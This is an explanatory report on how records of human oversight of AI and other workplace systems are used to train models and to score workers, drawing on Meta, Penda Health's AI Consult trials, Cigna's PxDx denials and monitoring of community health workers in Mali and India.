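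The programme was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), published on 15 September and drawing on Business Insider's reporting. The exposed data included private conversations. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on it.

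Meta's promise in April covered how the company would use the data. The exposure in June put employees at a risk the promise did not cover, because a colleague could have opened someone's private messages without Meta using them for anything. To find out whether anyone did, an investigator would need a log of who opened the databases, and Meta would hold that log too. Suspending the software does nothing about the two months of recordings Meta had already made.

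### From work records to training data

Meta intended its data for training from the start. Other employers record work for one reason and later use the records for training. Cullen and colleagues cite customer service calls, which companies have long recorded for quality assurance. AI firms that adapt a model for a client often ask for recordings of the client's best performers, so that the model can copy how they solve problems. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, has a model, NYUTron, trained on ten years of notes by its doctors and nurses.

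Oversight records suit this purpose well because they often pair an AI output with a correction. A developer learns almost nothing if the clinician in the earlier example chooses "Clinically justified" from the menu, but learns what to fix if she types that the dose limit is out of date for this infection. The most useful entries are therefore the ones that contain the most of the overseer's expertise.

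*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) defines "expertise capture" as the process by which workers' knowledge and judgement enter AI resources that their organisation controls. The worker keeps her knowledge, but even after she leaves, the organisation can keep using what she has put into words. The paper treats the result as jointly produced, because her expertise is mixed with the employer's data, its duties to clients and work that it paid for. The law professor Ajunwa takes a harsher view, using "captured capital" to mean the coercive collection and use of worker data to automate work and eventually displace workers.

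The two descriptions fit different cases. Meta's programme, with no opt-out and layoffs in the same week, is close to Ajunwa's description. A clinician who comments on a warning so that the next one will be right has chosen to share what she knows, although she may not have chosen everything the vendor later does with it.

Developers have other ways to get such data. Roytburg mentions reports from January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors, through the training-data company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material. Those contractors knew what the files were for, but their former employers and clients may not have.

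Vendors' own rules also affect how records are reused. When Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it used only those from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. On a company account, that choice may belong to an administrator rather than to the engineer whose decisions are in the transcript.

### What workers do when they find out

If workers know that records of their work may train a system to replace them, they have a reason to put less into the records. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 1,039 full-time American workers recruited through Prolific in early 2025. They randomly assigned each worker to watch one of two videos, each about two minutes long. Both videos described what AI can do at work, such as handling customer calls or filing expense reports, but only one explained that AI systems can learn these tasks from data that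 employers collect by monitoring staff.

Workers who saw that explanation were more likely to say they would refuse to document their work, give a recorded demonstration, accept more monitoring, or share work-related private messages and AI prompts. An index averaging the five kinds of refusal was 35% higher than in the comparison group, but only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The workers also said they would be more likely to slow down or avoid monitored systems, but this difference was not statistically significant.

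These were statements of intention, and people may behave differently when their manager asks. The researchers therefore also asked participants for permission to use that day's survey answers to develop AI. This was closer to their real interests, since many of them earn money by answering surveys and AI models can now imitate survey respondents. Most people in both groups agreed, and those who had seen the explanation were about 3% less willing.

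A later version of the paper, from March 2026, has a much larger result. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 Prolific participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Among those who had seen a video explaining AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The new video told participants that developers could use their own survey responses, which may be why it had more effect than a general account of workplace monitoring.

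Turning down real money is better evidence than a stated intention, but the survey-takers could refuse with a click and lose only the bonus. An overseer who must choose a reason before she can close a warning has less freedom, and is more likely to withhold information by giving a vague answer. *The Price of Obsolescence*, a planned experiment, would test the question on people further from the technology industry by asking factory workers around Delhi how much they would want to be paid to record their work as data for automation.

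### How one worker's data weakens another's position

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the choice that workers face. It covers one firm and several workers over two periods. In the first, workers do their jobs and decide how much of their knowledge to reveal. The firm may use the records to train an AI system, and in the second period it bargains with the workers over wages again.

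The main step in the model is that, if the firm and a worker fail to agree, the firm gets whatever the AI can produce instead of nothing from an empty post. If θ is the value of the worker's output, α the value of what the AI can produce in her place and γ the share she can bargain for, her second-period wage falls from γθ to γ(θ − α), or to zero if the AI produces more than she does.

Suppose three equally skilled workers each produce work worth 100 and can each bargain for half of what the firm would lose without them. Each earns 50. The firm then trains an AI that copies one of them and can produce work worth 80 in an empty post. Losing a worker now costs the firm only 20, so each worker's wage drops to 10.

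A worker who expects this can reveal less in the first period. In the model, this usually takes some effort, because she has to avoid documenting her work or stay off monitored channels. It also lowers her output and makes the AI worse. Cullen and colleagues prove that if workers can withhold everything without effort, and every worker's data improves the AI, nobody reveals anything. The AI then never becomes useful and first-period output falls to zero, so the firm and all the workers are worse off than they would be without AI.

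The same logic applies in less extreme cases. Withholding knowledge protects a worker less when her colleagues have already revealed it. If the AI copies the best of the three workers, one who keeps quiet gains nothing as long as the other two share.

Now suppose each worker owns her data, so the firm cannot use it in the second period without her agreement. Revealing more can no longer reduce her wage, because if they fail to agree, her data leaves the system with her. She has no reason to withhold what she knows, so the AI gets everyone's full knowledge.

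When the firm bargains with the first worker, however, it holds the records of the second and third, who know the same things. An AI trained on those records still produces 80 in her post, so her wage is still 10. The other two workers are in the same position. Each made a sensible decision about her own data, but that decision reduced the wages of the other two. Cullen and colleagues call this a competition externality, and they show that in a case like this one the workers lose even if they have all the bargaining power.

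The harm depends on how easily one worker's knowledge can replace another's. Many overseers' corrections are probably close to interchangeable. Once fifty clinicians have reported that a dose limit is wrong, the fifty-first report adds little, and a vendor would pay almost nothing for it. A specialist who recognises a rare error that nobody else catches could charge more.

### Bans, individual ownership and collective ownership

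Cullen and colleagues compare three policies with the usual arrangement, in which the firm owns the data. The first bans using workplace data to train AI, which they model as a ban on surveillance. The other two give ownership to workers, either individually or as a group. Under group ownership, workers bargain together, and if they can't agree with the firm, it can't use anyone's data.

These are the model's second-period wages for the three workers in the example if everyone shared their full knowledge in the first period. The right-hand column assumes a better AI that produces 120 in any post.

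| Who controls the data | Wage if the AI produces 80 | Wage if the AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use it | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 10 | 0 |
| Each worker | 10 | 0 |
| The workers as a group | 50 | 60 |

Because the example assumes full sharing, wages are the same whether the firm or each worker controls the data. In practice, workers would withhold if the firm owned the data. A ban protects wages but gives up the extra output of the better AI. Group ownership keeps that extra output and gives the workers half of it.

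The workers in the 2025 survey ranked the three policies differently. The researchers asked those who had seen the explanation of AI training about all three, and individual ownership was the most popular, with support of about 70% in the draft's text but 63.8% in its chart. About 46% supported group ownership, and about the same share supported a ban. Group ownership met more opposition, at 16.6%, twice the share who opposed a ban. People may like individual ownership because it lets them say no for themselves. A worker negotiating alone would find it hard to see the effect on colleagues.

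The case for group ownership is weaker outside the model. In the model, workers bargain as one union without quarrelling, but Cullen and colleagues accept that differences in skill could cause serious friction. A star performer whose recordings are worth ten times a beginner's might not want an equal share. Workers in the model also have no other employer to go to, so it probably overstates the losses of engineers with several job offers. It is also unclear what legal basis workers would have for owning data they produced with the employer's equipment and information.

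The model is also harder to apply to overseers because it counts only output and wages and leaves out the patient. A ban on training would protect the clinician's wage, but it might also stop the vendor from learning from her comment that its dose limit is wrong. A narrower rule could let the vendor use her comment to correct the tool but not to automate her job. Such a rule would be hard to write, since a tool that makes fewer mistakes also needs fewer people to check it.

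## How records become scores for overseers

Even if an employer never trains a model on its oversight records, it can use them to grade its overseers. It reduces hundreds of entries to one number per person, such as the share of proposals the person rejected last month, and compares the numbers. Most of these scores come from four calculations. One of them needs seeded errors, known mistakes someone places in the work to test whether the overseer catches them.

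| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Proposals she rejected or changed, divided by all the proposals she answered | Whether she ever disagrees with the AI | Whether she was right |
| Time per review | Total time between each proposal and her answer, divided by the number of answers | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the case | Whether she spent a longer gap checking |
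| Share of alerts left unresolved | Cases that ended with a serious alert still in place, divided by all cases | How often staff finish a case without satisfying the AI | Whether they missed the alert or had a good reason to reject it |
| Detection rate on seeded errors | Seeded errors she caught, divided by seeded errors she saw | Whether she notices that kind of mistake | How many sound proposals she also rejects |

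### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals and 42 of them are wrong. Reviewer A reads carefully and overrides exactly those 42. Reviewer B reads nothing and overrides 42 at random. Both have an override rate of 4.2%.

Each of B's overrides has a 4.2% chance of landing on an error, so on average she catches 42 × 0.042, or about 1.8.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, on average |
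|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Errors caught, out of 42 | 42 | 1.8 |
| Errors approved | 0 | 40.2 |
| Sound proposals rejected, out of 958 | 0 | 40.2 |

An independent expert could tell them apart by re-examining some of their decisions. Checking the 42 overrides is enough here, since the expert would uphold all of A's and only one or two of B's. But if a third reviewer overrode only the five most obvious errors and approved everything else, all her overrides would be correct, so the expert would have to check her approvals too. A random sample of 100 of them would contain about four errors, with only about a 2% chance of containing none.

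Seeded errors take less work to score, because whoever planted them already knows the right answers. If the employer plants ten, A catches all ten, while B has about a 65% chance of catching none. But a reviewer who rejects every proposal also catches all ten, so the employer also needs to know how often each reviewer rejects sound proposals.

Anthropic's researchers planted a dangerous command as a seeded error for Claude Code testers, and about 14% of them caught it. That rate is informative about the group but nearly useless for grading any one tester, because each faced only one planted command.

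### How many planted errors a fair score needs

Airports have long used threat image projection to test baggage screeners with seeded errors. Software sometimes adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The software stores her hits and misses under her login. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

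*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The screeners searched bags without software that detected explosives, but their work resembled overseeing a mostly accurate AI system in that real threats are rare and an inattentive screener can go unnoticed for a long time.

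Some planted images are harder than others, so a good screener can get a bad score by chance. The researchers therefore estimated the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Guidelines they cite accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual.

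Reliability rises with the number of test items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At this airport, a half-year score needed 125 planted images on average to reach a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 takes a test about 3.9 times as long, or roughly 480 images, but the average screener saw 345 in half a year. In the last of the eight half-years, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw.

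The requirement grew because hit rates rose towards 90%, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. The screeners may have improved, or they may have begun to recognise pictures they had seen before.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The scores still overstated performance, because screeners caught planted images more often than real items, of which they found 79%. The researchers also had no usable data on how often each screener stopped a harmless bag.

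A person overseeing an AI may not see enough planted errors for a fair individual score. If she answers 20 proposals a day and 2.9% of them are planted, as at this airport, she would need about 370 working days to see the 214 that gave a reliability of 0.8. A monthly score would be based on about 12 planted errors. If overseers differed as much as these screeners did, its reliability would be below 0.2, so most of the variation in a monthly ranking would be due to chance. The employer could still pool the results to see whether its staff as a group catch errors. A clinic would also have to give immediate feedback, as the airport does, so that nobody treats a patient on the basis of a planted mistake.

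### How Penda Health scored its clinicians

The Penda Health clinics in Nairobi scored clinicians on real alerts. In the first version of the clinics' tool, AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* measured how often they clicked it, using the software's usage data from 258,106 visits in 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months.

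The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 no longer waits for a request. Each time a clinician finishes filling in certain fields, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a colour:

- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
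- Red means a serious safety concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must acknowledge it before she can continue.

Penda's main score was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final AI call in any category was red. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, gets a red alert and removes the drug, the model runs again and will probably return green or yellow. If she keeps the drug, the treatment category stays red.

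Penda's leaders could view the notes that went into the model, the colours that came out and the final record of each visit, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They needed a comparison to interpret the left-in-red rate, because some visits would end in red even if clinicians never saw an alert. Korom and colleagues report that Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in "shadow mode" for the rest, analysing their notes and logging the colours without displaying them. Penda therefore also held left-in-red rates for clinicians who saw no alerts.

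At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good and decided to press clinicians harder to act on them. They told each clinician with the tool her own rate and her decile among colleagues. Experienced colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and managers publicly recognised people who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

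Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking. Park (2025), in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, reports that Penda also receives automatic evaluations of clinicians' strengths and weaknesses. Penda's head of medical services told her that the company hoped to give clinicians individual feedback, such as that someone manages obstetric cases well but should look into parts of paediatrics.

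Ranking people by tenths always puts someone in the bottom tenth, however well everyone does. The rankings are also noisy over short periods. The typical clinician with the tool contributed 395 visits over 11 weeks, or about 36 a week. If her true rate is 20%, chance alone can move her weekly figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

### Whether the score measured good care

Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The reported total is probably a mistake, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the AI group 20,859 visits and the paper gives it 20,589. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

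In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. They avoided one treatment error in every 14 visits. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

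OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the physicians who did the ratings. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some of the bias this could cause. But the physicians rated notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

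The sample also allowed the researchers to check whether the final colour matched the physicians' judgement. These are the shares of visits in which the physicians found an error:

| Final colour in that category | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

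The colours are clearly informative about diagnosis and treatment, so a clinic that finds many visits left in red has good reason to look at them. The score is much weaker as a grade for a person. The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red for treatment, and found one in about a third of those left in green. The colour made no difference for the choice of tests.

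Independent review is also an imperfect standard. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If an employer judged a clinician on one expert's opinion of a few visits, the result would depend partly on which expert it asked.

Korom and colleagues give three reasons why a visit might end in red: the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or chose not to act on it. In the case of an infant who died in the first month of the rollout, AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements or display red alerts reliably. That visit would count the same in the left-in-red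 rate as one in which the clinician had read and dismissed the alerts.

Some clinicians had reasons to reject alerts. In an anonymous survey, one complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient could not keep medicine down. Others asked for advice that reflected Kenyan guidelines and the drugs their clinics stocked. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates slipped back towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have been generally disengaged. Some may instead have decided that the alerts were often wrong for their patients, and the rate does not show which explanation is right.

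A clinician can also avoid red by changing her notes. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%. The researchers take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the AI flagged them, and the fact that physicians found fewer errors supports this explanation. But clinicians could also have learned to write notes the model wouldn't flag, and the researchers raise a similar worry about using AI models to grade the notes.

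It is unclear from these figures how much the individual scores helped. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The 13% reduction came in the seven weeks after Penda began its push. By then Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its alerts, and it introduced the rankings, coaching and recognition together. Acting on alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so a manager who also graded clinicians on speed would have given lower grades to those who used the tool as Penda wanted.

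### A trial without added incentives

Soon afterwards, a randomised trial at Penda tested AI Consult without adding incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

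The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis, or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The adjusted odds ratio was below 1, which favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The two measures probably differ because the groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it. The ratio's interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. NPR, the American public radio network, reported a 23% decrease, but that is the decrease in the adjusted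 odds, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed. It also quoted a co-author's estimate that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' decisions about the advice were justified in 28.4% of cases.

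### What a score for agreement rewards

The trial gives Penda a strong argument for encouraging clinicians to act on alerts. Most of the AI's advice was good, clinicians often did not follow it, and the panel usually thought they should have. If a clinic had to push all its clinicians either towards following the AI or away from it, pushing them towards it would prevent more mistakes.

Problems arise when the clinic uses agreement to grade people. The panel judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, the same as the number of errors in the two-reviewer example. A clinician who obeyed every alert would act on all 42 and have a left-in-red rate near zero. Reviewer A, who rejects exactly those 42, would leave 42 alerts in red and rank below that clinician.

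The trial's totals also give a range for how often a score for full agreement would mark down a clinician who was right. Clinicians departed from the advice, partly or completely, in 805 cases. The panel thought 284 decisions were justified, and at most 195 of these followed the advice fully. It therefore considered between 89 and 284 of the 805 departures justified (11% to 35%). The panel reviewed the cases afterwards without examining the patients, so the clinicians may have had good reasons that it could not see.

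Pressure to raise agreement rates could also spread the AI's mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from the earlier, on-request version of AI Consult. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations, or 58%, appeared in the final notes. Yet clinicians left their notes unchanged after receiving advice in 62% of all the records. The researchers warn that clinicians adopted harmful and helpful advice unevenly.

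Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 outputs from the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about one in 3,000. Either the tool changed between the two reviews or the reviewers disagreed about what counts as harm. An employer that chooses its own reviewers therefore has some influence over how accurate its AI appears.

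Penda could keep the benefits of the score by changing what counts as resolved. It could take a visit off the tally if the clinician changed the treatment or gave a reason for keeping it that an independent reviewer accepted. This would take reviewers' time, though they could limit that by checking a random sample of the reasons. The reviews would also give the team that maintains the alerts a list of the ones that clinicians rightly rejected.

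Vyonne Njeri, the clinician who credits the tool with catching an infant's heart defect, told NPR that its recommendations help her about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. A score for agreement does not account for advice that is correct but not worth acting on.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Time records are better evidence of poor oversight than of good oversight. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna lists the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and software flags claims that do not match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed denials of the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

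Internal documents showed that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The doctors signed in batches, so the average does not measure the time they spent on any particular patient. But if it is right, they cannot have opened and read the patient's medical file in most cases.

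Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Successful appeals could in principle have exposed bad denials. After Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, he appealed twice before an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. But in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of reversals would have been weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

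The same records exposed the doctors who signed the denials. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months, and ProPublica published the names of three doctors. But other people at Cigna had designed the process, in which doctors normally signed without reading.

A doctor who took longer could get into trouble too. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding on claims. Debby Day, a former medical director, told them that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right, and Cigna had threatened to fire her. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Day said that the speed of reviews helped to determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores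 to track individual doctors. Cigna also said that the dashboard the reporters had obtained was inaccurate and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use. By Day's account, her managers treated very short reviews as good performance, though outsiders saw them as evidence of neglect.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx denials, after Cigna submitted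 a sworn statement from one of its doctors.

Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the court that PxDx is an "algorithm". But the software proposed denials and doctors approved them, so the same question arises about the time records as it would with an AI system. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule both sides proposed, the judge would have to wait until March 2027 for the full arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

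## Community health and care workers under digital monitoring

Penda gave its clinicians coaching along with their scores. According to one former director, Cigna's managers pressed their doctors to work faster. Governments and charities have tried both coaching and pressure with community health workers and rural nurses, sometimes in randomised trials, so there is firmer evidence of their effects.

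### The workers and their apps

Community health workers provide basic care and advice, usually where they live and after brief training. India has about a million accredited social health activists, or ASHAs, all women. Each looks after roughly 1,000 people, visiting pregnant women and newborns and tracking vaccinations. The government classes ASHAs as volunteers and pays them a stipend plus a fee for each task. They typically make between $55 and $165 a month, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women*. Anganwadi workers are a separate group who run village childcare and nutrition centres. In the United States, home care aides help older and disabled people to wash, dress and eat.

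ASHAs' pay is still in dispute. Kurup (2026) reports in *Karnataka ASHA workers' long fight for raise and recognition* that ASHAs in the southern state of Karnataka ended a 13-day protest in November 2026. The chief minister said about 41,000 ASHAs were protesting and that they earned around 8,000 rupees a month, according to IANS's *Karnataka* (2026). The protesters wanted about 15,000 a month.

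Blondino, Knoepflmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The use and potential impact of digital health tools*, surveyed 1,141 community health workers online in 28 countries, most of them in Kenya and the Philippines. About 80% used digital devices, such as phones or tablets, for their work, and 84% were optimistic about what digital health could do for their communities. Both figures are probably too high for community health workers as a whole, because people who rarely go online were unlikely to see the survey.

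Rohini Pawar, an ASHA in Maharashtra, told New Lines Magazine that she keeps up with seven apps, along with WhatsApp groups, spreadsheets and paper registers. Most of what she types concerns patients, but she types it under her own login. An ASHA's fees depend on completing these records, so officials can also see from them what she has and hasn't done. Other apps record the worker directly by logging her location, her photograph or when she opens the app.

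Of the projects described below, only ASHABot, a chatbot for ASHAs, gives workers an AI model to use. The Mali dashboard, the attendance clocks and fingerprint readers, Shield 360 and American visit verification are ordinary record-keeping or tracking systems. Two of the later Indian attendance apps use facial recognition, a form of AI, to check the workers, but the workers don't check its output.

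### A personal dashboard in Mali

The best evidence that such records can help workers comes from Yirimadio, on the edge of Bamako, Mali. Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, randomly assigned 148 community health workers to monthly supervision with or without a dashboard from January to June 2016. All were paid about $70 a month for part-time work, which included at least two hours of home visits a day to look for sick people.

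Every worker, in both groups, had a supervisor whose only job was to supervise 15 to 20 people. Once a month the supervisor spent at least an hour visiting homes without the worker, to ask families about her care, and at least another hour watching her treat people. The two then talked in private for about 45 minutes. In the dashboard group, they also looked at a chart of the worker's previous month, which had three measures:

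- how many homes she had visited;
- the share of sick children under five whom she had treated within 24 hours of their first symptoms;
- the share of those children whom she had treated without any of 23 possible errors.

The chart showed her figures beside those of the best performer. Workers filled in paper forms, clerks typed the data into spreadsheets, and staff printed the charts.

| Home visits per worker per month | October–December 2015 | January–June 2016 | Rise |
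|---|---|---|---|
| With the dashboard | 294.6 | 544.1 | 249.5 |
| Without it | 291.8 | 501.4 | 209.6 |

The dashboard's effect is the difference between the two rises, about 40 visits a month, or 8% more than the comparison group made. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 76, so the true effect could be very small. Timely treatment and error-free treatment each improved by four to five percentage points more with the dashboard, but chance could explain those differences.

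Both groups improved far more than the dashboard can account for. Good supervision may be the reason, but the trial did not test this because everyone received it. Half the workers were also new to the job and would probably have sped up anyway.

The trial provides only weak evidence about whether the gain lasts. Performance in both groups levelled off during the six months, and staff fell behind with printing the charts, which left supervisors less time for their visits. Whidden and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 12-month evaluation of a self-tracking app for ASHAs. App users made 21.5% more visits than their peers, but visits fell in both groups over time, which the evaluators attributed to cuts in ordinary supervision.

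The charts also exposed problems that were not the workers' fault. Treating diarrhoea without zinc was an error under the protocol, but Mali had run out of zinc. The supervisor and the worker went over the chart together, so one of them could point out the shortage. A manager who saw only the error rate would have blamed the worker.

Supervisors phoned two households and one patient from each worker's records every month to check for invented visits, and they caught nobody falsifying data. ASHAs have more reason to falsify data because their fees depend on their entries. Sunita Rani, a union leader in the northern state of Haryana, told New Lines Magazine that some record unvaccinated children as vaccinated. She said that officials sometimes press them to do this to improve the officials' own figures, and that an ASHA needs those officials to approve her payment.

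Reviews of supervision broadly agree with the Mali result but give little support for dashboards themselves. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Westgate, Musoke and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 studies and programme descriptions and found no single best way to supervise community health workers. Evidence that digital tools help was still limited, and many programmes gave supervisors too little support. *Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches* links peer or specialist supervisors with better motivation and skills.

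How supervisors spend their time appears to matter more. *Best practices for designing interventions to improve health worker performance* cites an estimate that supervision has an effect 14 to 21 percentage points larger when supervisors work through problems with the health worker, though the estimate is only borderline significant. In *Core components of a Community of Practice*, a study of workers who trace the contacts of tuberculosis patients, one man said of his weekly report that "it helped me figure out my weaknesses". The report also listed the forms he had not yet submitted, so he could deal with them the same week.

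### Attendance records with penalties attached

Staff at rural clinics in India often did not come to work, a problem that coaching would not obviously solve. In Udaipur district, Rajasthan, a 2002–2003 survey found that the smallest government health posts were closed 56% of the time. Auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have about 18 months' training and also supervise ASHAs, staffed these posts.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a program in which the district tied nurses' pay to a reliable attendance record. Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave nurses at randomly chosen posts a tamper-proof machine that stamped the date and time, and they had to stamp a register three times a day. A nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did so again the next month, the government would suspend her.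 The researchers measured attendance separately through unannounced visits to the posts.

On Mondays, the programme monitored posts that had a single nurse, and at first this raised attendance. From May to October 2006, the nurse was present at 59% of Monday checks, compared with 30% at posts without a machine. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were present on only about a quarter of Mondays.

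Nurses began breaking their machines, as some had told Seva Mandir they would, and a few machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse whose machine broke did not have to stamp until a monitor replaced it, and he could replace it only if he found her at the post. Health officials also excused more and more absences as "exempt days" for surveys or vaccination work in the villages, where nobody could check. The official record therefore contained few punishable absences even though the nurses had largely stopped coming. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that officials found it easier to undermine the scheme than to cancel it, since it required nurses to come to work only half the time.

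Patients did not return even in the good months. Villagers may have given up on the posts, or needed longer to notice the change.

Karnataka tried a larger scheme in 2010, placing fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 primary health centres, again chosen at random. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) studied it in *The devil is in the details*. Staff gave a thumbprint at the start and end of each day, and the data went to a central office that was meant to deduct absences from their leave. The state never properly enforced the deductions, but staff presence still rose by 14.7%, with an 18% increase among nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists and no detectable change among doctors. Babies in the areas these centres served were 4.6 percentage points less likely to weigh under 2.5 kilograms at birth.

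This is the strongest case for monitoring attendance, because the benefit reached patients. But doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, although nobody was docking their leave, and fewer nurses, technicians and pharmacists applied to transfer there. Women in the area paid more to give birth and were less likely to know which state benefits they could claim. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for their lost freedom in ways the monitoring devices could not record.

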